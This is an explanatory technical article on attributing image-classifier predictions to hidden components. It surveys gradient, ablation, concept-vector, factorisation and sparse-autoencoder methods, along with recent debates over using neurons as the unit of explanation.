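# Attributing Vision Model Predictions to Hidden Components, Image by Image and Across Datasets

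## What it means to attribute a prediction to hidden components

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as dog breeds or bird species. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from example pictures instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network can therefore classify a picture correctly for a bad reason. If most training photographs of one product carry the same watermark, the network may learn the watermark, and its accuracy on similar photographs will not reveal the problem. Researchers use the term "spurious feature" for a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the object.

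The usual way to look for such problems is input attribution, which scores each pixel's contribution to one output and displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Latent attribution instead scores latent components, which are units inside the model that a method can score separately. A component may be a single neuron, a whole channel, a direction in the space of the network's internal values, or a feature from a dictionary learned by a second network.

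### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to this picture and becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final step can convert the scores into probabilities. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every picture.

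Each layer of a convolutional network has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. A middle layer might have 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. The neurons in a channel share the same weights, so they respond to the same pattern at different positions, which makes the whole channel a natural unit to score.

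The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map converts each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers with 768 entries in the smallest of the paper's three models. The network also gets a class token, which corresponds to no patch. In every layer, self-attention lets each token draw on all the others, and at the end the network computes its class scores from the class token alone.

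A transformer of this kind has no channels in the strict sense, but the values of any one of the 768 entries across all the patches form a similar grid of activations. After a few rounds of self-attention, however, the token that began as the top-left patch may carry information from anywhere in the picture, so a strong activation there is weaker evidence about the top-left corner than it would be in a convolutional network.

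### Scoring the pixels

Input×Gradient is about the simplest input attribution method there is. The gradient of a class score with respect to one input value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the value itself:

$$R_i^c(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the input values of picture $x$, $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$, and $R_i^c(x)$ is the relevance of that value for that class. One backward pass through the network yields all the gradients, so the method takes little compute. A heatmap usually shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue.

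Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much each input contributed to the output, which is normally what an explanation of a prediction should show. The gradient alone measures how much the output would change if an input changed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would yield more in the second. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

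When a classifier only adds up weighted pixels, the relevances are exact and sum to the class score. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) illustrates this linear case with handwritten digits. Nearly all the pixels of a written 3 count in favour of the class "3", and most of the pixels of a 6 count against the class "1".

Deep networks are not linear, so the formula gives only an estimate for them. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and gives a small network where the approximation fails. The network returns 0.1 when both inputs are −1 and 0.5 when both are zero. At −1, a ReLU on the way to the output is inactive, so both gradients are zero and both inputs get a relevance of zero, although together they account for the entire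 difference. Ancona and colleagues also found that, on the large convolutional classifier Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting whether pixels raised or lowered the score, and the heatmaps were noisy.

Researchers can also use other methods, such as Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which compute their scores differently. Input×Gradient is still in use, however. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that route their predictions through named concepts, shows Input×Gradient maps beside Grad-CAM maps.

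### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would show only which parts of an image mattered to a prediction, and most people also want to know why they mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. The model places three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+, and all three heatmaps highlight the eye region, so they don't explain why the predictions differ. Achtibat and colleagues find the reasons by examining the relevant hidden components. The prediction for the child rests on large irises and round eyes, and the one for the younger adult on a larger visible area of white around the iris and more apparent eyebrows. The prediction for the oldest person rests on heavy wrinkles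 around the eyes and on the lids, and on pronounced tear sacs beside a large nose.

Even with better pixel scores, a heatmap could not show how each component used a pixel, because it has only one number per pixel, which combines everything the network did with that pixel. If one component adds three points to the class score based on a patch of skin and another subtracts three based on the same patch, the patch gets a score of zero and appears unused.

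Birds are perhaps a clearer example, because their heatmaps hardly vary. Achtibat and colleagues report that the heatmaps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the map highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but it doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that people fill this gap by guessing what the model uses, and that they may guess wrong.

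It is harder to say how much this hinders people in practice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 participants and found that how much heatmaps helped them understand a model varied widely across three realistic scenarios. The experiments do not prove that the missing "what" was the cause, but the paper concluded that the field needed a different kind of information more than it needed better heatmaps. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which draws a separate map for each concept, still calls combining "where" and "what" a central open challenge.

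### Two relations, and why activation is not relevance

Going inside the network splits the question. There is a relation between the input and a component: what in the picture makes the component respond, and at which place. And there is a relation between the component and the output: how far that response raised or lowered the score. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, ask for both. They argue that work on sparse autoencoders had concentrated on what the components encode and neglected how they drive predictions. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.)

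Knowing only what a component responds to, or only how it affects the prediction, can mislead. In a classifier for skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues found a component that responds to a red tint in the background of the photograph and pushes the score towards "not melanoma". A doctor who knew only about the tint could not tell whether the classifier used it, and one who knew only about the effect on the score would have no reason to worry. The doctor needs both facts to see that a background tint is counting against a melanoma diagnosis.

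Methods for measuring how pixels affect the output work almost unchanged for hidden components. Input×Gradient, applied to a component's activation instead of a pixel value, estimates how much the output would drop if that activation fell to zero. Ablation sets the activation to zero, or to some other reference value, and measures the change. Linking the input to the component usually takes a heatmap for that component alone, together with reference images, which are pictures from a dataset that show what the component stands for. A person then has to look at those pictures and name the component. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their own subjective reading, so naming still involves some guesswork, though the guesses can be checked against the reference images.

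Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* that neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that internal representations are hard to compare across architectures. They therefore define and score concepts in the input rather than in the hidden layers, using concepts such as edges of known position and orientation. This gives every concept a clear meaning from the start, but it seems the explanation no longer identifies which parts of the network produced the prediction.

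The components with the strongest activations are not necessarily the ones that matter for a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues show this in VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, where four channels in one late layer all respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the four activate in partly the same places, so someone who saw only the activations might merge them into a single "button" component. But their relevance for the class "remote control" differs. Two channels that represent round buttons get mostly positive relevance, a channel that represents keyboard layouts gets negative relevance, and the fourth gets none, even though it also activates. On pictures of laptops the pattern is nearly the opposite, with round buttons counting against the class and the keyboard layout counting for it. The fourth channel is highly relevant for a different class, "typewriter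 keyboard".

A component's activation depends on the component and the image. Its relevance also depends on which output is being explained, so relevance can change sign while the activation stays the same. For example, in a last layer that only sums weighted activations, a component with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0 for the class contributes nothing, whereas one with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 6 contributes 3 points. Dreyer and colleagues accept activation as a stand-in for relevance when no particular output is at issue, but activation does not show whether a component is evidence for or against a class.

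### One image or many

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one image. For the woodpecker photograph above, one local explanation is that dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the "Northern Flicker" prediction. In another photograph where the dotted plumage is out of view, the same network might make the same prediction based on the red stripe.

Global analysis describes a component, or the network's strategy for a class, across many images. Elisha and colleagues, for example, describe "blue eyes" as globally important for the class "Siberian husky". They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activation space, sum its relevance over all positions in each image, and average the sums over the images of the class. A high average does not mean that the network relies on blue eyes to label every husky, since many huskies have brown eyes.

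Heatmaps alone are a poor basis for claims of this second kind. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a person would have to review all the images of every class by hand, and ImageNet, the standard dataset for this research, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. In the older literature, Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" differently. Their "local" attribution concerns tiny changes around an input and their "global" attribution concerns a feature's whole contribution relative to a baseline, but both describe a single image.

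The value of either kind of claim depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the scores match what the model computes. Plausibility is a poor substitute, because a heatmap that neatly covers a car looks right to a viewer even if the classifier relied on the road. The deletion and insertion tests, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed under those names, try to measure faithfulness without a human judge. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with the most relevant, and tracks the probability of the class. A good ranking makes the probability fall fast, which leaves a small area under the curve. Insertion restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise fast and leaves a large area. The choice of filler for the missing pixels matters, because an oval region restored onto a blank canvas can itself lead the classifier to predict a balloon.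 *RISE* therefore used a blurred copy of the picture for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. Both tests remain in use, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a heatmap method directly on smooth versions of them.

The same tests work for components, using activations instead of pixels. Dreyer and colleagues set activations to zero in order of relevance, or start with all of them at zero and restore them one at a time. For deletion, they try two orderings, one based on scores for the image being tested and one based on average scores over a reference set, so the same procedure can be used to evaluate both local and global rankings.

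## Choosing the components: neurons, directions and learned dictionaries

A hidden component's attribution score depends on how the researcher divides the layer into components. For example, if the last layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1 on some image, and the class score is twice the first activation minus the second, then the class score is 5. The neurons contribute 6 and −1, so the second neuron appears to be evidence against the class. But the activation vector (3, 1) also equals 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). If those two directions are the components instead, they contribute 2 and 3, and neither counts against the class.

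Both divisions add up to the same score, so the total can't show which is better. Researchers usually judge a set of components by whether people can tell what each one stands for and by how much of the layer's activity the set covers, two aims that often conflict.

### Neurons, channels and superposition

Single neurons and channels are the default choice because the network is already divided into them. They need no extra training, they account for the layer's activations exactly, and they are the same for everyone who studies the same network.

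The weakness of neurons, which Schnake and colleagues object to, is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This may be tolerable for a single picture, since the neuron's heatmap will usually show whether it responded to a cat or a car. An average over thousands of pictures is harder to interpret because it mixes relevance from cats with relevance from cars.

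One proposed cause is superposition. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. A layer of 768 neurons has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active on any one picture, they hardly interfere. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state the underlying assumption formally. A layer's activations $h$, a list of $p$ numbers, satisfy it if

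$$h \approx \sum_{j=1}^{c} z_j d_j, \qquad c \gg p, \qquad |d_a \cdot d_b| \le \delta \ \text{ for } a \neq b,$$

where the $d_j$ are directions of length one, $\delta$ is small, and only a few of the coefficients $z_j$ differ from zero.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes of polysemanticity. In the simplest, the layer has no more features than neurons and the features are at right angles to each other, but they don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, although a rotation would separate them without a larger dictionary.

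*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) starts with the neuron and splits it into purer features by identifying the circuits behind its different responses. Most researchers went further and stopped using neurons as the unit. Anthropic (2023) supported this, arguing that neurons do not match the units in which people can understand a network.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. To find one for "striped", a researcher collects pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. The component is now a direction that may involve every neuron in the layer.

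A CAV has a meaning from the start because a person chose the examples. But each concept needs its own set of example images, and the method can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. This is a serious limit when searching for spurious features, which are often cues nobody expected.

ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction), from 2019, works without hand-picked examples. It cuts the pictures of one class into segments at several scales, passes the segments through the network, clusters their activations and uses each cluster's centre as a CAV. The segments don't look like ordinary photographs, which may bias the result.

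### Matrix factorisation and dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and its successors all solve versions of one problem. Put the activations of $n$ pictures into a matrix $A$, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. The task is to find a dictionary $V$ of $k$ directions, and a matrix $U$ of coefficients that state how much of each direction each picture contains, so that their product comes close to $A$:

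$$\min_{U,V} \; \lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The methods differ in the constraints they put on $U$ and $V$:

- K-means clustering, which ACE uses, allows each picture exactly one direction. A photograph of a dog on grass has to count as dog or as grass.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles. It reconstructs the activations best, but it looks for directions in which the pictures vary, so it can miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class. It can also produce negative activations where the network, after a ReLU, has none.
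- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both matrices. A picture can only be a sum of parts, with no part cancelling another.
- A sparse autoencoder computes $U$ with a neural network and limits how many coefficients can differ from zero.

Single neurons fit the same scheme as the trivial case in which $V$ is the identity matrix and $U$ equals $A$.

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for explainability), another 2023 method from Thomas Fel and colleagues, uses NMF. It takes the activations for one class, averages each channel over all positions and factorises the resulting matrix. The image crops with the highest coefficient for a direction show what that direction represents. Because of the averaging, a CRAFT concept is the same wherever it appears in the image. The related method ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) factorises before averaging,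 which keeps the positions. Both methods factorise each class separately, so a "grass" concept found for one class has no formal link to one found for another.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the extraction methods on the next-to-last layer of three convolutional networks, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. They got these results for ResNet50, a standard classifier.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
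|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of reconstructions from the nearest real activation (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

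Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best compromise. It does not have the outright best score in any row, but its reconstruction error is close to PCA's and its directions are much more stable. Results on the other two networks are similar, except that NMF has the lowest distance between distributions on EfficientNetV2, at 0.38 against 0.46 and 0.47. None of the five measures tests whether people can understand the concepts, so Fel and colleagues rely on earlier user studies for that. When they repeated the comparison at different depths of ResNet50, the last block generally scored best.

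A component can activate strongly without being relevant to the prediction, so every method in this family also needs a separate step that scores each direction's importance.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error term

The comparison left out sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the one Fel and colleagues used as an illustration had only ten features. Dreyer and colleagues have since trained SAEs with 30,000 features on CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned pictures and score how well a text fits an image. One dictionary covers the whole dataset, so a feature stays the same from class to class. SAEs can also handle negative activations, which NMF cannot.

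An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations, and a decoder, which adds up one fixed direction per feature to rebuild the original. To keep most features at zero, some SAEs add a penalty on the size of the feature activations during training. Those of Dreyer and colleagues simply keep the 64 largest and set the rest to zero. The result is a decomposition of the layer's activations $x$ for one picture:

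$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction and $b$ is the same for every picture. The error term $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE does not rebuild, and it differs from picture to picture.

Attribution cannot assign a concept to the part of the class score that comes from $\varepsilon$. If the score is a weighted sum of the layer's values, with weights $w$, it splits into $\sum_i a_i (w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot b + w \cdot \varepsilon$. For a score of 12, the features might supply 9 points, the constant 1 and the error 2, and there are no reference images for those last 2 points. Training makes $\varepsilon$ small, but a small error that points along $w$ changes the score more than a large one at right angles to it.

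Researchers handle the error $\varepsilon$ in different ways. Fel and colleagues feed the reconstruction to the rest of the network instead of the real activations, so, strictly speaking, their scores describe a slightly altered model. Dreyer and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ as a fixed extra term while estimating the effect of switching features off. This preserves the original prediction but leaves part of it unexplained.

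Dreyer and colleagues also counted the different concepts that each way of dividing CLIP's final embedding yields. For every component, they collected the pictures that activate it most and chose the best-fitting label from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The SAE features received 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the principal components. Part of this gap is unavoidable because PCA yields at most one component per dimension, roughly a thousand here, and each component gets one label. Many of the SAE features are also hard to interpret. In one CLIP model, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 pictures, and for most of those the top pictures did not look much alike.

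### Fragmented concepts and unstable dictionaries

Two papers from October 2026 report more basic problems with SAEs on image models. Mencattini and colleagues found that SAEs often split one visual concept into fragments. For example, the feature that should cover a lawn misses parts of it, and different features represent neighbouring patches of the same grass. The relevance of "grass" would then be spread over several features, each of which might look unimportant on its own.

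They trace the problem to the training objective, which adds up errors and penalties patch by patch. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the total, so the objective does not favour features that cover a connected region. But real activations depend on position. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predict its activations better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

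Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch two sets of feature activations. The first set describes what the patch shares with its surroundings. One encoder estimates this set from the neighbouring patches alone, and training penalises differences between the first sets of adjacent patches. A second encoder produces the other set, which describes whatever is left, such as an edge or a small object.

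On synthetic data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE won 96% of the matched comparisons on average. Mencattini and colleagues then tested it on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using scenes with hand-outlined objects and regions. For each class, they compared the best single feature with a linear classifier trained to detect that class. With SAEs that keep only the largest activations, the feature's score relative to the classifier rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of how well the features follow region boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

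The drawback is usually a larger error term. Ordinary SAEs reconstruct the DINOv2 activations better, and their advantage in explained variance grows from 0.11 for broad patterns to 0.37 for fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts do not lie in the fine detail, but their tests measure concepts rather than predictions. They may be right about lawns and ceilings, yet a classifier that tells breeds apart by their fur could depend on that detail.

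The other problem is that an SAE's features can depend on its random starting point, or seed. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations of 768 numbers from known dictionaries, so they could check whether SAEs recovered the right directions. They paired each learned direction with a true one and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. A standard SAE that keeps the largest activations scored 0.98 with 3,072 true directions, but essentially failed with 12,288, scoring 0.18.

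Choi and colleagues suspected the encoder, which has to guess all the feature activations in one pass. When they kept a trained dictionary fixed and optimised the activations for each input instead, the activations came closer to the true ones, but only where the dictionary was already good. They therefore removed the encoder from training altogether. Their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), solves a small optimisation problem for every input $x$:

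$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty favours few active features. Because the penalty also shrinks the features that remain active, ConSDL refits their sizes without the penalty before updating the dictionary. Another term discourages near-identical features from being active together. Adding it reduced the number of duplicates in one CLIP dictionary from 5,564 to one.

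ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. Real models have no known true dictionary, so Choi and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and compared the results. Across two image models and two language models, matched ConSDL directions had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The feature activations showed a clearer gain, with consistency 13.3% above the best competitor's. Training takes more computation, and the experiments cover only fairly small models. Choi and colleagues also describe earlier remedies, including one that restricts each direction to mixtures of real activations.

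Features that agree across seeds can still be too narrow for an explanation. In CLIP, a standard SAE learned one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL learned five, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Choi and colleagues count this as finer detail, but someone who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the bottle still has to add the five scores together.

### The return to neurons

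An SAE's error term and its dependence on a seed both come from training a second model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the second model is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata had helped build the original case for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 whose signal appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation.

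The more direct evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. When Cammarata improved the architecture but kept the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack unrelated things together, but the smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones.

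This is strong evidence that mixed neurons are not inevitable in image models. It helps less if you must explain an existing model and can't retrain it, although Cammarata reports that even the messiest neurons in the original architecture come to respond to related things. The essay acknowledges that the percentages also depend on a judgement about what counts as one thing.

Older evidence from the same network points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into purer features. Cammarata's architectural explanation is about the late layers, so it does not obviously account for these results.

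Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it respond, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. If image models behave the same way, a neuron with several meanings could still be a sound component for explaining one image, even if its average over a dataset remains hard to interpret.

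Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation in terms of neurons could therefore have too many parts to read, even if each part is easy to understand.

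The two camps sometimes mean different things by "neuron". Tigges and colleagues study the units inside the small feed-forward network in each transformer layer. Dreyer and colleagues compared their SAE features with the entries of CLIP's final embedding, each of which is a sum over the outputs of many such units. Dreyer and colleagues' label counts are therefore weak evidence about whether the feed-forward neurons of an image transformer are readable.

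## Scoring components on one image with gradients and ablation

Pixel methods carry over to hidden components because the part of a network after a hidden layer is a smaller network. Splitting the classifier at the chosen layer gives $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ turns image $x$ into activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and $g$ turns those activations into $y$, the score for the class in question. Explaining $y$ by the activations is then the same problem as explaining it by the pixels, with $g$ in place of the whole network.

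### Grad-CAM's channel weights

Grad-CAM is best known for its heatmaps, but it starts by weighting channels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to things like object parts but still record where each one is. Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. A backward pass from the class score gives a gradient for each of these activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the channel's $Z$ positions to get a weight, multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

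$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap $L$ is coarse, only 14 by 14 in VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Occlusion maps, made by covering one patch at a time and rerunning the classifier, look very similar but take far more computation.

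For latent attribution, we need each channel's contribution to the Grad-CAM heatmap, $\alpha_k A^k$, before the contributions are summed. This is a rough score, because Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over positions before multiplying by the activations. Suppose a channel has two positions, with activations 3 and 0 and gradients 1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and summing gives the channel a score of 3.

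The two calculations give the same result when a channel's gradient is the same at every position. This happens in networks that average each channel over the image and pass the averages to a linear last layer. In these networks, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, CAM (class activation mapping), which uses the last layer's weights.

### Activation×gradient and ablation

Activation×gradient multiplies each activation by its gradient. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) describes it as a generalisation of Input×Gradient to any hidden layer. A channel's score is the sum of these products over its positions.

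Ablation measures a component's effect directly instead of estimating it. Dreyer and colleagues connect the two in one line:

$$R_j = y - y|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The left side is ablation and the right side is activation×gradient. The approximation uses the slope of the score at the current activation, so the two sides are equal if that slope stays constant as the activation goes to zero. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the slope changes along the way.

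Zero is not the only possible reference value. Activation patching, a technique from research on language models, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a contrasting input. For a photograph of a dog on grass, that could be the same dog on sand. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the resulting change in the score with a gradient:

$$\Delta y \approx (a_j^{\text{ref}} - a_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

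With a reference of zero this is activation×gradient with the sign reversed, since $\Delta y$ counts a drop as negative.

The choice of reference matters because ablation shifts activations away from their usual values rather than really removing anything, as Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. The later layers then respond to the shifted values. Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is inactive on most pictures, but if a neuron's activation always stays near 10, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and part of the measured effect may come from that.

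The gradient estimate is popular because it takes little compute. Ablating $N$ components one at a time takes $N$ extra forward passes per image, and the version of ResNet-50 that Shah and colleagues study has 22,720 filters. Activation×gradient scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass, and a contrasting input adds one more forward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so ablating every filter in this network would take roughly 7,500 times as much compute as activation×gradient.

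Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head (one of several units that move information between tokens in a transformer layer). It was poor for large ones, such as the entire state passed from one layer to the next. Nanda therefore recommends using it to find candidates, which a researcher can then check by real patching. A false positive leads to only one extra check, but the researcher will miss an important component if its estimate is near zero.

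Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for misses of this kind and found two common causes. One is a flat region in a later non-linear function, where the gradient is close to zero although a large change would move the output. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score directly and subtracts 9 indirectly, through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a ninth, the estimate is zero.

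To handle flat regions in attention, they recompute that step exactly and use gradients only from there on. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, since the two effects can't cancel in every repetition.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors also follow patterns. In a small test on the language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many of the errors on a single input had the same sign. Their method therefore measures a representative sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B,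 this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

All three studies tested language models, so they are a good guide to what can go wrong with the gradient in an image classifier, but not to how often it does.

### When either of two components is enough

Sometimes ablation itself gives a misleading zero. Take a classifier with one component that detects a dog's head and another that detects its body, and suppose the score for "dog" is

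$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

The score rises with $a_1 + a_2$ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. On an image with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, the sum is 2, where the score is flat. Both gradients are zero, so activation×gradient gives each component 0. Ablating one component leaves a sum of 1 and a score of 1, so single ablation also gives each component 0, even though ablating both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

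Integrated gradients handles this by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activations $a$. Applied to a hidden layer, it gives

$$R_j = (a_j - a_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_j}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Both activations rise together from a baseline of 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and each component gets a relevance of 0.5. The relevances add up to 1, which is the difference between the scores on this picture and at the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property, called completeness, for any network whose gradients it can integrate.

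These answers are all correct, but they measure different things. The 0 from activation×gradient means that a slight change in one component would not change the score. The 0 from ablation means that completely removing either component alone would not change the score. The 0.5 from integrated gradients is a component's share of the credit for the score's rise from 0 to 1. It doesn't predict the effect of any ablation, since ablating one component leaves the score unchanged and ablating both changes it by 1.

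The difference matters when searching for spurious features. If a watermark and the object are each enough for the prediction, ablating the watermark's component on pictures that contain both will have no effect, even though the classifier would give the same label to a picture that contains only the watermark.

The equal split also depends on the path. If $a_1$ rises first and $a_2$ follows, $a_1$ gets all the credit and $a_2$ gets none. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, the total depends only on the two endpoints, but the division among the inputs depends on the path between them. The straight line follows from a few axioms, including that the method should treat symmetric inputs alike, and other axioms would justify other paths.

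### Internal influence and conductance

Interpolating a hidden layer's activations along a straight line can give combinations that no image would produce. A researcher can avoid this by fading the image in from a baseline, such as a black image, and letting the network compute the activations at each step, although the faded images may look odd.

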